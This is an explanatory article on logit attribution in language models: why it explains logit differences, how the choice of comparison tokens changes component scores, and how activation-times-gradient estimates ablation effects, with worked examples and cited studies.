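# Logit attribution with activation times gradient: finding the components of a language model that raise one token against the rest

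## Logits, components and the question the method answers

Logit attribution is a way to explain a single prediction of a language model. Given some text, the model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, as a candidate for what comes next. Logit attribution is used to estimate which internal parts of the model raised one token's logit above the others', and by how much. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network arrives at its outputs by studying its internal numbers.

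The activation-times-gradient version is appealing because it takes little compute. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that some part of the network outputs on a given text. A gradient is how fast a chosen output changes as that activation changes. One forward run and one backward run of the model give both for every part. Switching parts off one at a time takes a separate run for each, and even the smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads and tens of thousands of neurons.

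### From text to logits

GPT-2 and nearly every large language model after it are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the tokens before it. The model starts by looking up a vector for each token of the text. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) describes the largest GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers. Each layer adds something to every token's vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own.

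The components that add vectors to the residual stream are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head brings in information from other positions. It scores how well each position so far matches the current one, turns those scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions. An MLP layer works on one position alone. Each of its neurons has a fixed output vector, which the layer multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the stream.

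It makes sense to score a single head because each head adds its own output to the stream. Textbook accounts stack the results of all the heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large matrix, which hides the separate outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the matrix splits into one block per head, so the textbook description is equivalent to heads that run independently and add to the stream one by one.

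After the last layer the model normalises the stream, which means rescaling it to a standard size. Each token t has an unembedding vector u_t, and its logit z_t is the dot product of u_t with the normalised stream at the last position. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

### A logit as a sum of contributions

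Write x for the final residual stream at the last position, c_0 for the embedding it started from, and c_1, c_2 and so on for the outputs of the heads and MLP layers. Since every component only ever adds, x is the sum of all the c_k. Many recent models use a normalisation called RMSNorm, which divides x by its root-mean-square size ρ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ. So

z_t = u_t · (γ ⊙ x) / ρ = Σ_k u_t · (γ ⊙ c_k) / ρ

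where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The term for component k is its direct contribution to the logit: what its output adds through the residual stream alone, bypassing later layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the standard name for this calculation, direct logit attribution.

The quantity ρ depends on all the components together, so the usual practice is to freeze it at the value it took on the prompt in question. GPT-2 uses an older normalisation, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average coordinate. Elhage and colleagues point out that this subtraction is a fixed linear operation, so again only the rescaling needs freezing. With ρ frozen, the sum is exact for the original run, but it does not predict the logit in a run without one of the components, since ρ would then be different.

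Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, checked the identity on Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers of 32 heads each. Each prompt contains sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for complaints, and then asks for the label of a new sentence. They measured the model's preference for the right label over the wrong one in nats, or natural-log units, where one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The summed contributions matched the measured preference with a mean error of 0.045 nats, presumably because they ran the model in low-precision arithmetic. On prompts with twelve examples, the preference averaged 0.68 nats. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66 nats and attention in layers 21 to 29 contributed 0.14, while the late MLP layers subtracted 0.11.

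### Why the target is a difference

A logit has meaning only relative to the other logits, so it is not enough to explain z_t, the logit of the token the model chose. Adding the same constant k to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(k), which cancels and leaves every probability unchanged. A component can therefore make a large direct contribution to a token's logit without making the token more likely, if it raises every other token's logit just as much.

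A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show what can happen:

| | John | Mary | the | Probability of John | John's logit minus Mary's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting logits | 2 | 1 | 0 | 66.5% | 1 |
| Add 3 to all three | 5 | 4 | 3 | 66.5% | 1 |
| Add 3 to John, 4 to Mary, 3 to "the" | 5 | 5 | 3 | 46.8% | 0 |
| Subtract 1 from Mary only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 78.7% | 2 |

Explaining John's logit alone would give equal credit to the components behind the second and third rows, although the second row's component did not change how likely John was and the third row's made John less likely. It would give no credit to the component behind the last row, the only one that made John more likely. The last column shows the correct effect for all three.

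Logit attribution therefore explains a logit difference, m = z_t − z_c, where t is the target token and c is a comparison token (some versions average over many comparison tokens). The softmax denominator is the same for both tokens, so m is also the difference of their log-probabilities. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives this as the reason for working with differences. In the sum above, u_t becomes u_t − u_c and the rest is unchanged. A positive contribution now means that a component raises the target token's logit relative to the comparison token's.

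Attributing a raw logit can give misleading results because the logit includes an arbitrary offset. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) compared several methods that trace a prediction back to the input tokens. One of them, AttnLRP, works backwards through the network, dividing an output value into shares that add up to that value. GPT-2's raw target logit is around −100. Applying AttnLRP to this logit produced shares with a negative total on 99.5% of examples, and the method scored 6% on a faithfulness check where chance is about 50%. Nearly all of what it attributed was that offset. Chen and colleagues switched to the target's logit minus the vocabulary average, or to a logit difference where the task had an obvious rival token.

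The idea predates language-model interpretability. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) studied image and DNA classifiers and proved that a neuron with equal weights to every class has no effect on the softmax output. They therefore subtracted each neuron's average weight across classes from its weight to each class before computing scores.

A logit difference can also miss some effects. A component that raises the logits of John and Mary equally, relative to all other tokens, makes John more likely but does not change m, so the choice of comparison tokens matters a good deal.

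### The indirect-object task

Most methods in this area are first tested on one small grammatical task. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", a competent reader continues with "John", the indirect object, rather than "Mary", the subject, who appears twice. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, on such sentences, built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

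However, the correct name's probability averaged only 49%. Given those odds, most of the remaining probability must have gone to words that are neither name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the task. The gap from 99.3% probably has the same cause, since scoring higher than one other name is easier than scoring higher than the whole vocabulary.

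The task suits attribution because the right answer is a single token and the sentence supplies a natural comparison token. The mechanism is also largely known. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads that together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Duplicate Token heads detect that a name has occurred before. S-Inhibition heads use that signal to steer later attention away from the repeated name, and Name Mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The same study found Negative Name Mover heads, which lower the correct name's logit, and Backup Name Mover heads, which take over the copying only when the regular ones are removed. Researchers can therefore test a new attribution method on GPT-2 small by checking whether it picks out heads already known to matter.

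### Gradients, ablation and patching

The gradient g of the logit difference m with respect to an activation a has one entry for each coordinate of a. Each entry is the rate at which m changes with that coordinate when the other coordinates of a are held fixed and all later layers are recomputed. So g includes a component's indirect effects on the output as well as its direct effect, but only for very small changes.

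Ablation makes a large change instead. The experimenter replaces the component's activation with a reference activation a_ref, reruns the model and records how much m changes. Zero is the simplest reference, but Wang and colleagues found it noisy, perhaps because later layers depend on the component's average output. They replaced each head's output with its mean over sentences that use three unrelated names, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Alice gave the bag to". A mean over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats, because one repeats in every sentence.

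Gao and Gao ran into a more severe version of the same problem. To test whether the heads they had identified were enough for the task, they kept those heads and replaced the output of every other head at the last position with its mean over ordinary text. With rare words as labels, the preference for the right answer fell from 1.13 nats to −0.79. Keeping a random set of heads of the same size gave −0.83, so the test did not distinguish the identified heads from random ones. It did distinguish them when the means were taken over closely matched prompts.

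Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another prompt. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the first run processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and the second processes "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but inserts, at one layer and position, the activation saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Other names for the technique include causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024). *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) notes that circuit studies often measure the result as a logit difference. It also proves that patching one site at a time cannot detect some interactions between sites.

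Ablation and patching measure a total effect, the change in m when a component changes and every later layer responds. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, relates this to the direct contribution by writing the logits, leaving normalisation aside, as W_U a + W_U R(a), where W_U is the matrix of unembedding vectors, a is one head's output and R(a) is everything that comes after it. The first term is the head's direct effect, and the second contains its indirect effect, which can be much larger or have the opposite sign.

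Gao and Gao measured both the direct and the total effect of twenty heads that fetch the matching label. They patched in those heads' outputs from a twin prompt in which one example sentence belonged to the other class, and the preference shifted by 1.08 nats. When they repeated the patch while holding the inputs of the last six layers at their original values, which blocks most of the later routes, the shift shrank to 0.39 nats. Roughly a third of these heads' effect reaches the logits directly, so a method that measured only direct contributions would have greatly underestimated their effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the two measures only weakly related across most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model.

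### Sparse features as components

Heads and neurons are built into the model's architecture, but they are often hard to interpret, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that approximates an activation as a short sum, a ≈ b + Σ_i f_i d_i, where b is a constant, each d_i is a learned direction and f_i is its strength on the current token. There may be many thousands of directions, but training pushes all but a few of the f_i to zero on any one token. Each direction is called a sparse feature, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as legal language or a particular city. A transcoder has the same form but predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so its features can be used in place of the layer's neurons. Both methods leave an approximation error, which a careful attribution includes as a separate entry.

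Dividing a component's contribution into smaller parts can reveal large effects that cancel in the total. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), ordinary direct attribution credited the final layer with 0.7 logits of a 4.31-logit difference. The paper applied a sparse autoencoder to the unembedding direction, rather than the activations, and split the layer's contribution among the resulting features. Features for verifying and checking contributed 3.5 logits at that layer, but others, including some for "assume" and related verbs, cancelled most of that.

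### Where the method came from

The gradient part of the method comes from computer vision. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of an image classifier's output with respect to each pixel and drew the result as a "saliency map" showing where the classifier was sensitive. Shrikumar and colleagues found that multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value gives much cleaner maps, and described the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. Their paper mainly argued for a different method, DeepLIFT, which replaces gradients with differences from a reference activation.

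The logit half of the method began with nostalgebraist's post introducing the "logit lens", which multiplies the residual stream from the middle of GPT-2 by the unembedding matrix, as if the model had already finished. The resulting guesses are often sensible and improve with depth. When a sentence about GPT-3 is cut off at "an aut", the guess is "oreceptor" in the middle layers and "oregressive" in the later ones. The lens doesn't always work. On the example passage in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it gives nothing readable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. But if the unembedding can decode the whole stream, it can also decode one component's share of it. A year after the post, Elhage and colleagues set out the view of the residual stream in which those shares add up, working with toy models of at most two layers and no MLPs.

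According to Ferrando and colleagues, Yin and Neubig (2022) used gradients to score how much each input token contributes to a language model predicting one token instead of another. Sarti and colleagues (2023) applied the same contrast to internal components, using a single forward and backward pass. This version scores a component with activation a by multiplying each coordinate of a by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that coordinate, then summing the products: Σ_i a_i · ∂(z_t − z_c)/∂a_i.

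## Comparing the target token with one alternative or with an average

Computing a logit difference requires choosing what to subtract from the target token's logit. In the indirect-object task the choice is easy, because the sentence contains just one wrong name. But after "The capital of France is", a model could continue with "Rome", "Oslo", "the" or any of about fifty thousand other tokens, and a component may score highly against one of them and zero against another. When researchers scored the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, they found that the choice matters in large models too.

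Each choice defines a direction in the space of the final residual stream. Write h for the normalised stream γ ⊙ x / ρ, so that every token j has the logit z_j = u_j · h. Any metric m that depends only on the logits then has the gradient

∂m/∂h = Σ_j w_j u_j, with w_j = ∂m/∂z_j

A component's direct contribution to m is the dot product of this direction with the component's rescaled output. The backward run for effects that pass through later layers starts from the same vector. So the comparison tokens affect the calculation only through the weights w_j.

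In a logit difference the target has a weight of +1, and the comparison tokens have negative weights that add up to −1. The total is zero, which is why a constant added to every logit cancels. If v_j is comparison token j's share of the negative weight, then

u_t − Σ_j v_j u_j = Σ_j v_j (u_t − u_j)

A component's score against an average is therefore the average of its scores against the individual tokens. This makes the average easy to interpret, but it can hide differences among the individual scores. A component with an average score of 1 could score 1 against every comparison token, or 3 against a third of them and 0 against the rest.

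### Three components and four tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, and three components make these direct contributions to their logits:

| Component | Paris | Rome | Oslo | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which raises all city names | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B, which responds to "France" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, which raises every token | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total logit | 9 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

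If nothing else contributes, the softmax gives Paris 78.3%, Rome and Oslo 10.6% each, and "the" 0.5%. With Paris as the target t, the components get the following scores. The last two rows use the model's probabilities as weights.

| Metric | Direction | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | u_t | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Difference from Rome | u_t − u_Rome | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Difference from "the" | u_t − u_the | 3 | 2 | 0 |
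| Difference from the mean of the other three | u_t − (u_Rome + u_Oslo + u_the) / 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Log-probability | u_t − Σ_j p_j u_j | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Log-odds | u_t − Σ_{j≠t} p_j u_j / (1 − p_t) | 0.07 | 2 | 0 |

C scores highest under the raw logit, even though it has no effect on the prediction. Subtracting any comparison term reduces C's score to zero. B scores 2 in every row except log-probability, which shrinks all the scores by the same factor. The choice of comparison mainly affects A's score, which ranges from 0 to 3.

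All of A's scores are correct. A doesn't help the model choose Paris over Rome, but it supplies three of the five logits by which Paris leads "the". Its effect on the probability of Paris lies between these extremes. Removing A would lower that probability from 78% to 71%, while removing B would lower it to 33%. Most real predictions involve some components that narrow the next token down to a category and others that pick out a member of that category. The choice of comparison tokens determines how much the first kind counts.

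### One alternative

Subtracting a single alternative token's logit suits a narrow question, such as why the model favors Paris over Rome. Equal contributions to both logits cancel, so only components that affect the two logits differently get a nonzero score.

This way of putting the question is known as contrastive explanation: an account of why one thing happened instead of a specified alternative, the "foil". Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, give one of Yin and Neubig's formulas for scoring an input token s:

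e_s · ∂(m_w − m_f)/∂e_s

Here e_s is the token's embedding, and m_w and m_f are the model's outputs for the predicted token w and the foil f. This is activation times gradient, with the input embeddings as the activations.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues proposed ALTI-Logit, which applies the same contrast without gradients. At each layer, it splits the attention output by the position each part came from and takes the dot product of each part with the unembedding vector. By the middle of the network, the stream at any position already mixes information from several words, so the method also estimates the mixing proportions and divides the credit accordingly. In their example, two positions add 10 and 4 logits to a prediction. The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's stream and a quarter of the second's, so it gets 5 + 1 = 6 logits. A word's contrastive score is its credit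 for w minus its credit for f.

Verb forms such as "has" and "have" make good foils because they differ only in number. Comparing them should cancel nearly everything that makes either one likely and leave the evidence that the subject is singular. In one of the paper's examples, the subject is "report", and ALTI-Logit shows that GPT-2 small relies on that word. The contrastive versions of gradient size, gradient times input and word deletion did not pick out "report", and they disagreed with each other. ALTI-Logit also ranked the grammatically decisive word higher than those methods did across sets of grammatical sentence pairs and the indirect-object task.

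A well-chosen foil is evidently not enough to make a gradient score reliable, at least when the activations are input embeddings. However, the test assumes that the model relies on the word a grammarian would point to, which may be false. In "Many people have", for instance, both "many" and "people" show that the verb should be plural. The researchers dropped two sets of sentences because so many had this problem.

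Outside grammar exercises, it can be hard to find a foil. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on standard benchmarks by attributing the logit of a wrong token minus the logit of a better one. To locate each error, they had four language models each propose the earliest token at which the output went wrong, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed. They then looked for an alternative among the most probable tokens at that point, and kept it only if the Qwen3 model reached a correct answer after the substitution. They also required a logit difference of more than 1, because a change in numerical precision alone can shift the difference by about 0.5.

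| Benchmark | Skill | Failures | Share with a clean pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long agent tasks | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Coding | 270 | 19.6% |

That is about 196 of 926 failures. Some of the rest would have passed under looser rules, because a small model may be unable to recover even from the right token. But many failures had several plausible places where the error began, or none, and several candidates for the better token. In those cases, there is no obvious alternative token to compare with the target.

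### An average over candidate answers

When a task has a fixed list of possible answers, the comparison can be the average of all the wrong ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, did this in a spelling task. Their prompts give a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and end with a new word, such as "dog has the first letter:". They measured

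m = z_y − (1/25) Σ_{l≠y} z_l

where y is the correct capital letter and l runs over the other 25. The direction is u_y minus the mean unembedding vector of those 25 letters. A component that makes the model output some capital letter, without favouring any one, gets a score of zero. The question is why the model chose D from the alphabet, and its readiness to answer with a letter at all is left out.

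They used the metric to study sparse features in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, by setting one feature at a time to zero. One feature is active on most words that start with S and looks like a detector for that letter. It is not active on the word "short", although the model can spell it. On that word, a feature for "short" had an effect of more than 6 logits, while every other feature's effect was well below 0.5. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature, its effect was no longer significant. The more specific feature had replaced the general one on this word, which they call absorption. The metric suited this purpose because the remaining effect had to be about which letter came next.

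An average over 25 letters responds weakly to a single strong rival, however. If a change to the model raises one wrong letter by 5 logits, the average rises by only 0.2, even if the model now gives the wrong answer. Chanin and colleagues considered subtracting the highest wrong logit instead:

m_max = z_y − max_{l≠y} z_l

This metric's direction is u_y minus the unembedding vector of the letter currently in second place, so it compares the target with a single alternative that can change from prompt to prompt. In the first four layers, this metric and the mean-based one gave nearly identical curves for how often absorption occurs, with slightly lower rates for the mean. Close agreement was expected, since removing a feature that carries the right letter should mostly lower that letter's logit, and both metrics count that drop in full. Component B in the city example behaves the same way,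 scoring 2 against any single token and against any average. The agreement is weaker evidence that the two metrics would match on components like A.

Some versions include the target in the average. With n tokens in the list, target included, this multiplies every score by (n − 1)/n and does not change the ranking. In the city example, averaging over all four tokens gives A 0.75 and B 1.5, instead of the 1 and 2 from averaging over the other three. The difference is negligible when the average covers the whole vocabulary.

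### An average over the whole vocabulary

Comparing the target token with the average over all tokens requires no list of candidates, so it works on any prompt. The metric is z_t minus the mean logit, and its direction is u_t − ū, where ū is the mean of all the unembedding vectors. Subtracting ū from every unembedding vector in advance doesn't change the model's probabilities.

With a realistic vocabulary, the result is different from the four-token example. Suppose there are 50,257 tokens, of which 500 are city names that component A raises by 3. A's average contribution across the vocabulary is then 3 × 500 / 50,257, or about 0.03, so its score for Paris is 2.97. B's score is still 2.00. A is now ahead of B, even if Rome and Oslo remain the only serious competitors and B is the component that raises Paris above them. Most tokens aren't cities, so subtracting the vocabulary mean is nearly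 the same as subtracting the logit of a random, unrelated word.

Centring a component's score removes the offset that has no effect on probability, but the remaining score gives a lead over a very unlikely token the same weight as a lead over the runner-up. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate what the centred score shows when they describe it as a measure of how much a component raises the target's probability. The score fits the question of why the model favours "Paris" over tokens in general, and a good part of the answer is that the sentence called for a city.

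*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature like A in an Anthropic model, which promotes the names of US state capitals in general. The paper introduced attribution graphs, which show how sparse features influence each other and the output on one prompt. The method replaces the MLP layers with transcoder features and holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values, so the direct effect of one feature on a later one is linear. The weight of the line from a feature to an output token is the feature's activation times a derivative.

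These graphs compare the target token with the vocabulary mean. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies the same algorithm to Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and states that the backward run for an output token starts from the token's unembedding vector minus the mean unembedding vector. The graphs therefore include features that only narrow down the category. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Some of the features that raise this token are specific to it, but others respond to being inside an acronym. The acronym features would presumably lose most of their credit if "DAG" were compared with another three-letter acronym.

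A graph usually contains more than one output token. By default Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, their open-source library for building such graphs, include the ten most probable tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability. This allows a reader to recover single-alternative comparisons, because the mean cancels when one centred direction is subtracted from another:

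(u_Paris − ū) − (u_Rome − ū) = u_Paris − u_Rome

Component A would have a line of weight 2.97 to each token, and the difference would correctly be zero. In one set of prompts in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, the model had to continue a sentence about a number of animals with "is" or "are", and the graph's output tokens were always one or both of those words. When both appear, the graph already contains the natural alternative to the target token. The library also lets a user choose a difference between tokens as the quantity to explain.

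Ameisen and colleagues prune these graphs automatically, without making that subtraction. To decide which features to keep, they discard the signs of the weights (or set the negative ones to zero), follow the influence along all paths, and average it over the output tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Since A has a positive line to Paris, Rome and Oslo, its influence adds up across them. A pruned graph will therefore tend to keep features that promote a whole category. To learn why one member ranked above the others, a reader has to look at how much more each feature promotes that member than the alternatives.

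Another weakness of the vocabulary mean is that it counts every token equally, however unlikely the token is to appear. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that clearly promotes "15" but also raises the logits of "gag", "duty", "temper" and "dispers". They think this does no harm, because a word like "duty" is very unlikely to be a plausible next word when the feature is active, even with a somewhat higher logit. The mean still gives "duty" the same weight as "16".

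A few implausible tokens can't move an average over fifty thousand, but a systematic effect on many of them can. Suppose a component lowers the logits of a quarter of the vocabulary by 4, and all of those tokens are fragments of words in scripts that the text isn't using. The mean logit falls by 1, so the component gets a score of 1 for Paris although the probability of Paris has hardly changed. It also gets 1 for Rome and for "the", so comparing the centred scores of two likely tokens would expose the problem. For direct contributions, a better check takes little computation. Multiplying a component's output by the whole unembedding matrix gives its effect on every token, from which one can read off the scores against likely rivals.

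### Weighting the alternatives by their probability

It seems natural to give likely rivals more weight than unlikely ones, and the log-probability of the target does this automatically. From the softmax formula,

log p_t = z_t − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Differentiating the last term with respect to z_j gives exp(z_j) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is p_j. The direction is therefore

u_t − Σ_j p_j u_j

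or the target's unembedding vector minus an average in which each token counts in proportion to its probability. That average includes the target, with weight p_t. Taking it out gives

(1 − p_t) u_t − Σ_{j≠t} p_j u_j = (1 − p_t) [u_t − Σ_{j≠t} p_j u_j / (1 − p_t)]

The weights inside the square brackets are the rivals' shares of the remaining probability, and they add up to one. The bracket is also the gradient of the log-odds of the target,

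log(p_t / (1 − p_t)) = z_t − log Σ_{j≠t} exp(z_j)

So the log-probability gradient is the log-odds gradient multiplied by 1 − p_t, and it shrinks towards zero as p_t approaches 1. In the city example the factor is 0.217, so B's log-odds score of 2 becomes a log-probability score of 0.43. If Paris had a probability of 99%, B's log-probability score would be 0.02.

On a single prompt, this factor, 1 − p_t, is the same for every component, so log-probability and log-odds rank the components identically. The rankings can differ when scores are averaged over many prompts, because the factor changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose a component has a log-odds score of 2 on each of two prompts, and the model gives the right token a probability of 50% on the first and 99% on the second. The component's log-probability scores are then 1 and 0.02, so the second prompt adds almost nothing to the average.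 The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_t, so the gradient of the loss gives the same scores as log-probability with the sign reversed.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed how much the factor can matter in the related problem of finding the training documents behind a model's answer. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns, so they knew which documents were responsible. Standard methods compare the gradient of the loss on a question with the gradient of the loss on each document. A document's gradient is a sum over its tokens, and cross-entropy gives little weight to tokens the model predicts confidently, which can include those that state the fact.

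In one of the paper's tests, the simplest such method retrieved 1% of the right documents with cross-entropy and 35% with log-odds. Keeping cross-entropy but counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens gave 30%, and both changes together gave 100%. Across several methods and datasets, the two changes together improved retrieval by 35 to 72 percentage points. The gradients in these experiments are with respect to the model's weights rather than its activations, but the factor arises in the softmax, before the backward pass reaches either. Log-odds is therefore the safer choice for averaging component scores over prompts, though the experiments don't measure how much it would help there.

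Log-odds is similar to subtracting the strongest rival's logit from the target's. The term log Σ_{j≠t} exp(z_j) is a smoothed maximum of the rivals' logits. When one rival is far ahead of the others, the term nearly equals that rival's logit, and the direction is nearly u_t minus that rival's unembedding vector. This is useful when the target has a very low probability. If p_t is 0.1%, the comparison is mostly with the most probable tokens, and the factor of 1 − p_t is so close to one that log-probability gives almost the same result.

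When no rival is far ahead, the comparison depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. Component A scored only 0.07 because Rome and Oslo held 97.6% of the probability that Paris did not. In the indirect-object task, by contrast, GPT-2 small's averages leave the wrong name with less than 3% of the remaining probability. Log-odds would therefore compare the right name almost entirely with words that are neither name, and a component that raised both names equally would keep nearly all of its score. Wang and colleagues were asking which name the model picks, and the plain difference between the two names is much better for that question.

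Another drawback of the probability-weighted metrics is that their weights depend on the component being measured. A logit difference is linear in h, so with the normalisation frozen, subtracting a direct contribution lowers the difference by exactly that contribution. Log-odds can change by a different amount because the weights change too. In the city example, subtracting A leaves Rome, Oslo and "the" all at 4. This makes their weights equal, raising the weight of "the" from 2.4% to a third, and the log-odds of Paris fall by 0.38 instead of the 0.07 that the gradient suggests. At the original weights A looks almost useless, partly because A has already reduced the weight of "the".

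### Other tokens for the same answer

All these comparisons depend on the subtracted tokens being real alternatives to the right answer. Vocabularies often contain several versions of a word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space, as well as near-synonyms. A component that promotes the right answer will usually promote these too.

Comparing "big" with a single alternative such as "large" cancels whatever raises words for size in general, and leaves only what favours one word over the other. An average over the vocabulary hardly has this problem, since a few variants among fifty thousand tokens have almost no weight.

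The risk is greatest for log-odds, where a variant of the target token can have most of the weight in the average. Suppose the model gives 45% to "Paris", 45% to "paris" and 10% to everything else, and component B raises the logits of both spellings by 2. "paris" has 0.45/0.55, or 82%, of the remaining probability, so the log-odds score subtracts 82% of B's effect on "paris", and B's score falls from 2 to 0.36.

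The remedy is to treat the variants as one answer. If T is the set of acceptable tokens and P is their total probability, the log-odds of the whole set are log(P / (1 − P)), with the direction

Σ_{i∈T} (p_i / P) u_i − Σ_{j∉T} p_j u_j / (1 − P)

B's score is then 2 again. The analyst still has to choose which tokens belong in T. This is easy for two spellings of Paris but harder for answer labels such as "A" and "B", whose meaning changes with the prompt.

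## Multiplying an activation by its gradient

Once an analyst has chosen the comparison tokens, the metric m is a single number that depends on every activation in the model. The activation-times-gradient score estimates how far m would fall if one component's activation changed from a to a reference activation a_ref. It extrapolates linearly from the original run, whereas ablation reruns the model with the changed activation and measures the fall directly.

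### The derivation

Think of m as a function of a, with everything after the component recomputed from a. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by its value there plus its slope times the distance moved:

m(a_ref) ≈ m(a) + (a_ref − a) · g

where g is the gradient of m with respect to a in the original run. Rearranging gives the estimated drop in m:

m(a) − m(a_ref) ≈ (a − a_ref) · g

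If a_ref is zero, the right-hand side becomes a · g, the activation times its gradient.

The estimate is exact when m changes linearly between a and a_ref. Suppose a is the single number 2 and m = 1 + 3a. The slope is 3, so the score is 2 × 3 = 6, and setting a to zero also lowers m by 6, from 7 to 1. Now suppose m = 4a − a²/2. At a = 2 the slope is 2, so the score is 2 × 2 = 4, but setting a to zero lowers m by 6. When m is saturated, small changes to a barely move it but a large change would, so the score can be near zero for a component that matters a lot.

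The formula is older than its use on language models. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Figurnov and colleagues (2016) and Molchanov and colleagues (2017). Both groups were trying to make image networks faster by skipping computations that had little effect on the output.

### The algorithm

Scoring every component on one prompt takes six steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the activation of every component of interest at every token position.
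2. At the last position, where the model predicts the answer, compute m from the logits, for example the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".
3. Run backpropagation from m. This is the procedure that computes gradients in training, but here the weights stay fixed and the useful output is the gradient of m with respect to each saved activation.
4. Subtract the reference activation from each saved activation. A reference from another prompt requires a second forward run, and a reference of zero requires nothing.
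5. Multiply each coordinate of the result by the matching coordinate of the gradient. The products form the attribution vector.
6. Add up the entries that belong to each component to get its attribution score.

Components at earlier positions get scores too, because attention heads carry their information to the last position.

One backward run is enough for any number of components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) assign each of N components a variable. Raising the variable from 0 to 1 moves that component's activation from its original value to its value on another prompt. Exact patching reruns the model N times, each time with one variable set to 1. The gradient estimate needs only the rate at which m changes as each variable starts to rise from 0, and backpropagation computes all N rates together.

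### The saving in computation

Nanda introduced the version with a reference from another prompt in *Attribution Patching*, as a fast substitute for activation patching. A backward run takes about twice as much computation as a forward run, so the whole calculation takes about as much as four forward runs. The largest GPT-2 has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward runs, about 30,000 times as much computation.

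Nanda concedes that this comparison is somewhat unfair. A researcher could first patch each head at all positions together, which takes only 1,200 runs, and then patch separate positions only for the few heads that mattered. But shortcuts like this help less with small components such as neurons. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a 1,024-token prompt. Exact patching would need a separate run for each.

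In practice, researchers usually use the scores as a filter. Kramár and colleagues sort the components by the absolute value of their scores, then run exact patching on them in that order to rule out those that only looked important. This procedure found the important components with less compute than the other fast methods they tried. But it misses components whose scores are wrongly close to zero, because nobody gets far enough down the list to check them. Nanda therefore considers false negatives a much worse problem than false positives.

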